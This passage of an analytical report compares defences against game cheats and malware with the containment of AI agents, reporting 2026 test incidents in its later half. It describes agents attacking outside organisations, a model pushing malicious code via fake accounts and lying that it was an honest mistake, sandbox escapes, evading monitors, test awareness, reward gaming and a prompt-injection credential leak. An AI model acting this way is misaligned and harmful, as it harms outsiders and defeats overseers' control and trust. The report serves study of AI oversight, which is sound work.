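The effect on that seller was permanent, but other sellers met the demand. More than six years later, Collins and colleagues tracked ten cheats for *Overwatch 2*, which were available 73.8% of the time on average. Nobody seems to have published figures on cheating in *Overwatch* before and after the judgment, so it is unclear whether players noticed any improvement.

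Bungie had a different result with several sellers of *Destiny 2* cheats. When Collins and colleagues checked their sites, all of them were still in business selling cheats for other games, but only Ring-1 still sold one for *Destiny 2*. Bungie won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats, and in 2023 it won cases against Veteran Cheats and Ring-1. A judge at first dismissed its copyright claim against Aim Junkies, but Bungie continued the case and won a jury verdict of about $63,000 in 2024.

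Bungie's lawsuits therefore helped its own game, but other companies still faced the same sellers. This is displacement from one target to another, although the sellers already had cheats for many games and may not have sold more of them as a result. The researchers looked at what was publicly on sale, so they would have missed any *Destiny 2* cheats that sellers offered privately.

By the researchers' formula, Lavi Cheats earned between $76,000 and $436,000 a month in late 2023, so the $6.7 million award against it equalled at least 15 months of revenue and perhaps more than seven years. The site could stay open because damages can be impossible to collect when a seller lives in another country, hides their identity or takes payment in cryptocurrency.

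### Arrests in China

In March 2021 police in the Chinese city of Kunshan, working with the game company Tencent, announced that they had broken up what they called the world's largest cheating operation. They arrested ten people, destroyed 17 cheats and seized assets worth about $46 million, including several luxury cars. The operation had sold cheat subscriptions for games such as *Overwatch* and *Call of Duty: Mobile*, and police put its revenue at about $76 million.

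Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that one of China's top cheat sites, apparently in the same case, earned at least $350,000 a month. At that rate, it would take about 18 years to earn $76 million, so the two figures cannot both describe the ordinary income of the whole business.

The police counted arrests, cheats and money, which don't show how many players stopped cheating or how soon others found another seller. There is no public series of cheating rates in the affected games, so the duration of the effect on players is unknown. The arrests probably hurt this group much more than a civil judgment would have, because its members lost their freedom and much of their money.

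Game companies can also ban the people who buy cheats. Across the 15 games that Intorqa studied, companies banned an average of 413,000 players a month. Intorqa argues that these bans have not ruined the sellers' business, because a banned player can buy another account cheaply. If its estimate of the market is right, companies ban fewer than one in twenty cheat subscribers each month.

### How long a takedown lasts

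Police act against malware networks more often than against cheat sellers, and researchers watch those networks closely, so it is easier to see when a network comes back.

Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers, so the infected computers contacted the police instead of the criminals. In April the police used that connection to remove the malware. The operators of another network, TrickBot, later helped rebuild Emotet, and researchers found new infections in November. By March 2022 Emotet was again sending enough email to change Proofpoint's industry-wide totals.

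Operation Endgame, a series of actions that Europol coordinates, goes after several such networks at once. Its first large round, in May 2024, took down more than 100 servers, another in May 2025 about 300, and one in November 2025 more than 1,000. These numbers measure police work, not its effect on crime. The table shows how long three of the best-known targets of police action, and the ransomware gang LockBit, took to reappear.

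| Target | Police action | First reported return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 | Almost 10 months |
| Bumblebee (Endgame) | May 2024 | October 2024 | About 5 months |
| DanaBot (Endgame) | May 2025 | November 2025 | About 6 months |
| LockBit | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 days |

The table is not a fair sample, because a network that never returned would not be in it. The date of return can also be misleading, because a gang can reopen quickly and still lose most of its business if other criminals no longer trust it. LockBit had a new website within five days, but police had embarrassed it by taking over the old one and publishing details about its members. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that LockBit's income fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

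The opposite error is also possible, because a gang's name may disappear while its members carry on under a new one or join another gang. Judging whether a takedown reduced crime requires a measure that covers all the gangs together.

### Ransom payments from 2019 to 2026

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, usually in cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrency transactions are public, so Chainalysis can add up the payments to accounts it has linked to gangs. It put the 2023 total at about $1.25 billion, a record. It first estimated that payments fell by around a third in 2024, to about $814 million, after police acted against LockBit and another leading gang, ALPHV, shut down. In early 2026, Chainalysis estimated the 2025 total at about $820 million.

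Chainalysis tends to raise these totals later, as it finds more of the gangs' accounts. Its first figure for 2023 was only $1.1 billion, and it also raised its figure for 2024. So the fall from 2023 is probably real but somewhat smaller than it first appeared. The fall has lasted for at least two years, longer than any of the four gaps in the table.

Police action was only one cause. About 85% of cases handled by Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, ended in payment at the start of 2019, compared with 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups allow more organisations to recover without paying, and some have learned that a gang may keep stolen data even after being paid. Coveware's clients sought professional help, so they are not typical of all victims, but a change in clients is unlikely to fully explain such a large fall.

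Lower income did not lead to fewer attacks. Chainalysis reported that ransomware gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, while total payments fell slightly. That would mean about two-fifths less money per claimed victim. Gangs invent some victims and often leave out those who pay quickly, so their claims are only a rough guide to the number of attacks. A victim who refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work, so more attacks can do more harm even as gangs earn less.

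### Fewer attackers or richer ones

Rising cheat prices can make attackers richer. Suppose that 1,000 people each pay $40 a month for a cheat, giving the seller $40,000. A stronger defence then doubles the price to $80. If 600 customers stay, the seller takes $48,000. There are 40% fewer cheaters, but if the seller's costs have risen by less than $8,000, he has more money to spend on getting past the next defence. If only 400 stay, he takes $32,000 and may have trouble paying for new development.

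Which of these happens depends on how many customers leave, and the Birmingham study did not count customers for each game. It did count cheats, and its availability data included 29 for *Fortnite* and 17 for *Valorant*, compared with 11 for *Counter-Strike 2* and three for *Battlefield 1*. *Fortnite*'s huge number of players may explain its many cheats, but sellers still found both well-defended games worth the effort.

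Riot reports a low cheating rate in *Valorant*, which suggests that high costs deter many would-be cheaters. But Riot has had to keep adding stronger measures to hold the rate down. Higher cheat prices are therefore as consistent with escalation as with stabilisation, unless the defender can keep the rate low without spending more or using more intrusive measures.

The market for phone attacks has moved towards fewer, richer attackers. Brokers now offer several times what they did in 2015 for a working attack, and for years these high prices kept the best attacks in the hands of governments. That depended on the attacks staying secret, and ordinary criminals have now obtained some of them through leaked tools.

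Ransomware gangs' total income has fallen, which is more encouraging than a rise in their prices. According to Chainalysis, they took about a third less in 2025 than at their peak in 2023. With less money they can buy fewer exploits and pay fewer people, though so far they have responded by attacking more victims.

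## What tests and incidents show about AI systems under containment

Cheat sellers and ransomware gangs attack for money, so a defence can beat them by making attacks unprofitable. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, do not work for money. An agent may break a limit because doing so looks like a way to finish its task. During tests in 2026, agents from several developers attacked real people and organisations on the internet. Investigations of these attacks offer some evidence on whether the containment of AI systems has begun to escalate.

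### How developers contain and monitor agents

Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, and its network rules determine which outside computers the agent can contact. Developers can also limit the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open files and accounts. For example, an agent that fixes errors on a website does not need the key to the customer database. Publicly released models usually also have classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour.

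Monitoring begins with a log of the agent's actions. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a violation before it happens. The logs are far too long for people to read in full, so developers commonly have another AI model review them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that this second model reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and is used alongside ordinary network security.

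Some monitors watch the agent as it works and can block an action. Others search old logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of work by its Claude models. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed a serious incident because it overlooked the set of records that contained it.

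### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

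In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and then submitted malicious code to an unrelated public software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer warned about the code, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious part again. It continued until the run reached its length limit. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).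 The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. No monitor was watching the exercise itself. The malicious code failed because a maintainer refused it and a member of the public became suspicious and examined it safely. The institute concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

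Flaws in the exercise partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended solution out of bounds, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also did this in runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for the institute with a simulated internet. They wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

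A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

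| Change to the summary | Mythos 5's answer when asked | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| About four clarifications | Usually that the attack was out of bounds and would harm real people | Continued the attack |
| All 16 clarifications | The same, more often | Continued in all 25 runs |
| All 16, plus an explicit instruction not to attack | No figure | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and continued anyway, so a mistake on that point cannot explain these results. The explicit instruction worked much better than the facts that should have led to the same conclusion, but it still failed in about one run in eight.

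Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of simulation, although many real programmers use them. It made this claim more often as the attack went on, but another model judged that in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the clearly invalid arguments always favoured continuing the attack.

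This is a problem for automated review because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a harmless explanation that the agent has stated as fact. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident for this reason.

### How newer models differed

The replay always started in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had planned. To find out how often models would start an attack themselves, the researchers also created 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote for not trying in the other runs.

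| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
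| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

There is no single trend across the industry. Anthropic's rate rose steeply with Mythos 5 and then fell to almost zero, while OpenAI's rose with each model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the OpenAI increase in September.

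The last column qualifies some of the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model that behaved the same way might have succeeded. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, since the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Other agents that reached outside systems

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. All four tests came from the same outside company, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

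Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google's model gained access to three outside systems. In the best-known OpenAI case, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, investigated and found that the agents had set up a message board and begun researching ways to cheat. METR had over a thousand extremely long records to review, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. A small part of the attacking agents' activity was missing from the records.

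People often describe these incidents together as escapes, which is misleading because in the institute's test and in Anthropic's four incidents, the agents used a connection that people had left open, deliberately or by mistake. The incidents show more about how agents behave without a barrier than about whether they can get through one.

### The rise in test suspicion

Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders less often in the institute's exercises, but they also more often stated that they might be in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a low attack rate in tests may not carry over to real use.

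Researchers have measured test suspicion in several ways, and the results vary enormously.

| What researchers counted | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that raised the possibility of a test of its conduct, in the institute's simulated exercises | Mythos 5 | 2% |
| Answers that named such a test as a purpose of the exercise, when asked afterwards | Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Internal signs of test awareness that affected a choice, in Anthropic's audits | Opus 5 | 32% |
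| The same | Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| The same | Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| The same | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Runs in which it considered whether it was in an evaluation, in one of the institute's pre-release tests | Mythos 5.2 | 96% |

The audit figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The 96% figure, for a pre-release version, comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Models now clearly suspect more often that they are being tested, but comparing 2% with 96% doesn't measure the increase, because the figures come from different tests with different definitions. The method also makes a large difference, since Mythos 5's result was 2% when researchers waited for it to raise the subject and 45% when they asked it directly.

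Other developers' models recognise tests too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Whether this is an escalation cycle

With AI agents, three processes could supply the repeated moves and replies of an escalation, and they work very differently.

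An agent can adapt within a task. Mythos 5, for example, changed its story after a developer questioned its code. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told that a monitor was watching. But the next run normally starts from the same model with no memory of the previous one, whereas a cheat developer keeps what he learns from every ban.

An agent can pass its discoveries to later agents by leaving something behind, so it is important to clean up after each run. In the institute's test, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left. The institute worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what remained.

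The second process is training, which changes the next model. The company that builds the sandbox usually also trains the agent, an advantage game companies have never had over cheats. It can train models to respect limits, but training can also make matters worse by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that let the model finish tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound, though they had no access to details of the training. Training that punishes only the violations a monitor catches could similarly favour models whose violations go unnoticed.

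Finally, people change the defence. After July, UK AISI stopped allowing open internet access by default and began adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each exercise has a permitted solution. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. These measures cost more and make tests less realistic, so they count as a defensive move. But there is no public evidence yet that a later model has adapted to them, so they do not establish a cycle of escalation.

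The pressure to keep strengthening defences is nevertheless growing. In another of the institute's experiments, agents tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This resembles half of a time-shift experiment, in which newer attackers are tested against an unchanged defence. Mythos 5.2 did better even though, as far as the published account shows, nobody had trained it against that sandbox.

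The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result therefore suggests that ability is rising, but that refusals partly offset the rise and the monitor still works against difficult attacks.

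Monitors that read reasoning face a similar pressure. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing it down gives a monitor less to read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A developer may then need more intrusive tools to keep the same level of oversight, even if no agent is trying to evade it.

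### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to its models' falling violation rates. The institute cannot rule out that newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

Some evidence suggests that newer models do behave better. Anthropic and the institute used different methods, and both found far less of this behaviour in newer models. The models' stated reasons also changed. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because something was in its way, while its successors mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or out of bounds. Test recognition would also have to be very common to explain the whole fall. Anthropic's audits found that test awareness affected a choice in 32% of Opus 5's records. If awareness prevented attacks at that rate, a model that otherwise behaved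 like Mythos 5 would still attack in about 41% of the institute's exercises, but Opus 5 attacked in 1%. However, the audits used different scenarios, and the exercises may have been easier to recognise as tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that better recognition of tests may partly explain Opus 5.5's perfect record. They found that models generally did not attack when they suspected that their conduct was being tested, and newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5 did.

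Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the exercises it takes to be real, the same rate as Mythos 5 in the institute's exercises, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of exercises, testers will record attacks in only 3% of the total (60% of the remaining 5%). The recorded rate would fall twentyfold even if the model behaved no better when it thought its actions were real. This example assumes that suspicion prevents every attack, which nobody has shown, and the institute's 96% includes any run in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. Still, a large fall in the recorded rate isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

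Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the institute's exercises that the results it received were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. An agent may treat an attack as harmless if it believes its surroundings are simulated, but may behave especially well if it suspects its conduct is being tested. Researchers need to record these two beliefs separately, because combining them could hide both effects.

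### Data that would separate the explanations

Developers could start by publishing separate violation rates for runs in which the model suspected a test and runs in which it did not. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 measures how often the model is aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes its behaviour. The comparison would still be imperfect, because scenarios that look artificial may also give the model less incentive to break the rules.

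An experiment that directly changes how strongly a model suspects a test would give stronger evidence. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data and tool responses can give a test away, so researchers could run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions. They could also weaken the internal signals associated with test awareness. If violations rise as suspicion falls, recognising the test was holding the rate down. If violations stay the same, better conduct is the more likely explanation.

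Evaluators should also run older and newer models on both published and new tests. A model that behaves well on published tests but badly on new ones has probably learned to recognise the published ones. Running Mythos 5 on the new tests would show whether those tests are simply harder.

The most direct evidence would come from real work, where models rarely suspect that anything is staged. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models mentioned being in a simulation during the company's internal use. A developer could count violations in such work, using the same definition for old and new models and giving them comparable tasks and the same access. The count would include only the violations that monitors notice, so researchers would also have to plant known violations in the logs and measure how many the monitors miss.

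## Which lessons carry over from cheats and malware to AI

Writers on AI agents often compare them with older security threats. Harvard Business Review's *AI Agents Act a Lot Like Malware* (2026) does so in its title, and *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends that AI developers copy the overlapping defences and constant updates of cybersecurity. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to protect them within existing security frameworks, but warn that rules written for people do not always suit agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, puts more emphasis on what is new. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agents a "qualitative shift" in how software operates.

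*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with insiders, people who misuse access that their employer gave them. Malware usually has to break in, whereas an agent starts with working credentials because it needs them for its job. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the insider analogy "precise" and claims that no test before release can detect an insider agent. But that follows from its definition of one, which covers only agents that behave correctly in tests. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test, so tests can catch some dangerous agents.

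Others object to treating agents as adversaries at all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, the computer scientist Salvatore Stolfo said that none of the models in recent incidents "went rogue", because they were pursuing the goals people had given them. That may be true, but an agent is an adaptive adversary if it tries another way when a defence stops it, even if it has no malice.

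### Six conditions

Whether a defence carries over to AI depends on why it worked against cheats or malware.

| Condition | Cheats | Malware | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine | The cheater | The victim, who wants the defence to work | Usually the developer or its customer |
| How many independent adversaries there are | Many sellers and their customers | Many criminal groups and some governments | Many copies of a few models, which may fail alike or cooperate |
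| Whether they can retry and learn | Yes, for years | Yes, for years | Within a task, and between tasks through training or anything they leave behind |
| Whether the defender can change the adversary | No | No | Yes, if it controls the model |
| What restriction costs legitimate use | Privacy, and sometimes access to the game | Software or hardware that stops working | Some of the access that makes the agent useful |
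| How much failure is tolerable | A low rate of spoiled matches | Some, if victims can recover | Some in low-risk work, very little where harm is severe or permanent |

The AI column applies to models that the developer keeps on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a machine the developer cannot monitor, and the developer cannot retrain or recall that copy. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, left its test sandbox in August 2026 to fetch the answers to a benchmark.

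### Closing a route

Microsoft could restrict AutoRun because it controlled Windows and few people needed the feature. The same conditions often hold for AI developers, who control their sandboxes and can run many tasks without the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, and to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed.

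A route that the agent needs is harder to close. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine and can contact only approved addresses. One of those addresses was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude send a user's documents through that connection to another person's account. Anthropic kept the connection but limited it to requests from the user's own session.

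Developers may never be able to close some routes of attack on AI systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. Security specialists often compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a website becomes a command to its database. SQL injection is now rare because programmers learned to keep commands separate from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. He points out that a language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, so attackers may always be able to confuse it.

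He therefore recommends limiting what a confused agent can do. One proposal is to reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that an email from a stranger could never trigger a payment. According to The Record, one person who made such a proposal admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Jagex's trade limits in *RuneScape* had the same drawback.

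### Withholding information

An agent cannot leak a password it never received, just as a cheat cannot reveal an opponent's position that the server never sent. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious instruction. Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic found that its filters had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from a legitimate user. Keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak however convincing the instruction was.

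Withholding the secret also works well for AI agents when they can do their job without it. But an agent can search for information itself, whereas a game client mostly receives what the server sends. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought the answers to their test might be there. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) adds that they also searched the company's internal messages for information about their own evaluation.

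A company also struggles to keep details of its defence secret if agents read its documents. After the February exercise, Anthropic staff shared the malicious instruction in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the text so that they could tell if an agent picked it up.

### Controlling the hardware

A console maker loses physical control of a console when it sells it, but an AI developer can keep its model in its own data centre, where neither the agent nor any outsider can open up the hardware. In this respect, AI developers are in a stronger position than Microsoft was with the Xbox One.

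The software around the agent is still exposed, though. Green reports that OpenAI's agents could reach the network only through a server that supplied software packages, and got out by finding previously unknown flaws in it. Anthropic found that widely used isolation tools held up in its products, while a component it had written itself failed. Those tools had already survived years of attack, much of it from the sort of people who write malware, which is one way AI developers benefit directly from the older contest with malware.

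Isolation can also hide the agent from defenders. Some of Anthropic's business customers complained that their endpoint security products could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Raising costs

Raising costs can drive a cheat seller out of the market, but it doesn't work on a model, which has no expenses or income. Making a task harder can stop an agent that lacks the ability to do it, but only until a more capable model arrives.

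The nearest equivalent to a budget is a limit on time or attempts. Anthropic reports that in one public test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Limiting attempts therefore greatly reduces the risk. The attacker in this test was outside the model, but an agent trying to escape its sandbox can benefit from repeated attempts in the same way.

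Limiting how long an agent keeps trying also restricts its legitimate work, because persistence is part of what makes it useful. An agent that gives up after three failed attempts to repair a program will cause fewer incidents, but it will also repair fewer programs.

### Hiding what was detected

Riot delays some bans so that cheat developers cannot tell how their cheats were detected. With AI, the learning that matters most happens in training, which the AI developer controls. During training, a model could learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to commit the violation.

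An AI developer can choose much of what its next model learns from, whereas Riot can only slow down what its opponents learn. Anthropic, for example, built a monitor for some of its training environments and modified it so that training would not reward evasion. This control is imperfect, since Anthropic found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking.

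Delaying the response to a violation carries over badly to AI. Riot can let a cheater spoil a few more matches, but an AI developer can't let an agent keep attacking a real company. Green reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

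If an agent is blocked immediately, it learns that it was detected, which could help it adapt. In its own high-risk tests, Anthropic therefore ends the whole task as soon as its monitor blocks an attempted escape, so the agent cannot use what it has just learned.

### Removing the adversary

Police in Kunshan arrested ten people and closed a cheating business. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* points out that an attack by an autonomous agent may leave nobody to arrest. Arrests also work partly by deterring others, but nobody has shown that deleting one model makes another more careful.

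AI developers can retrain or withdraw the adversary, whereas game companies have no such control over cheat developers. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier copy.

Retraining is an imprecise way to fix a model. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In later simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. So a developer can create an adversary by accident if its training tasks reward cheating. When Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of them. It fixed those before using them again, but it missed other flawed environments.

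Withdrawal is more certain but often incomplete. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model it does not intend to release. This keeps the model away from outside users but does less to prevent incidents like OpenAI's, because those agents were working inside the company's own training and testing systems. OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

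### Why developers may have the easier task

An AI developer can watch its opponent, the model, more closely than any game company can. It can often read the model's reasoning and rerun the same decision many times, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed Mythos 5's attack. The developer can also apply a successful correction to every copy of the model it runs, whereas banning one cheat seller leaves the others in business.

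Ordinary mistakes also contributed a lot to the failures of 2026. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts blame preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Security companies had seen similar behaviour before. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent at the startup Armadin that tried to break out of a virtual machine during a basic exercise. Armadin's staff then added guardrails and explicit rules about what the agent could do.

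Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in the tests that went wrong. It later reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. Models had used several configuration errors but had not compromised outside systems. These results suggest that basic precautions prevent many incidents, although Anthropic was assessing its own precautions.

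### Why capable agents may be harder to contain

Capable agents can work quickly and in large numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages before and after breaking into Hugging Face. Organisations respond much more slowly. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident involving a human insider.

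Agents in separate sandboxes can also influence each other. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that this makes a computer worm possible, because a message can take over one agent, which then passes it to the next. OpenAI has shown that such messages can copy themselves between models, though Green had not seen one spread in real use. If one did, the comparison with malware would be very close.

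A more fundamental difficulty is that AI agents need access to do their work. A game works without giving cheats any access, so Riot loses nothing when it blocks one, but an agent that can do nothing dangerous may be unable to do much useful work. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive.

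People do not reliably supervise that access. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its requests for permission to act. Many requests were no doubt harmless, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous ones users missed, but Anthropic found that users paid less attention as the requests accumulated. An automatic replacement for user approval missed about 17% of the cases in which the agent overstepped its task.

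Anthropic's own assessments have become less confident. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without detection. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Developers have the greatest advantages when an agent has a narrow task and needs little access. Most of the 2026 incidents did not test a sealed sandbox, but OpenAI's agents had only one permitted connection and found a way through it. As agents get more connections, developers have to secure more possible ways out, and sealing the machine protects them less.

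### One failure in 10,000

Alderson argues in *AI safety vs security* that nobody would consider a security flaw fixed if the fix worked only 99.99% of the time. A fix that fails once in 10,000 attempts may still fail often in a system that is in constant use.

If each of 10,000 independent tasks has a 0.9999 chance of going right, the chance that they all go right is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%.

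| Number of tasks | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 tasks to 1%, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in a million per task.

Cheaters affected about 0.7% of ranked matches in Riot's games, roughly 70 times the rate of one in 10,000, but the games remained popular. A spoiled match wastes perhaps half an hour for each of the other nine players. The damage does not spread to the next match, and Riot can ban the cheater later.

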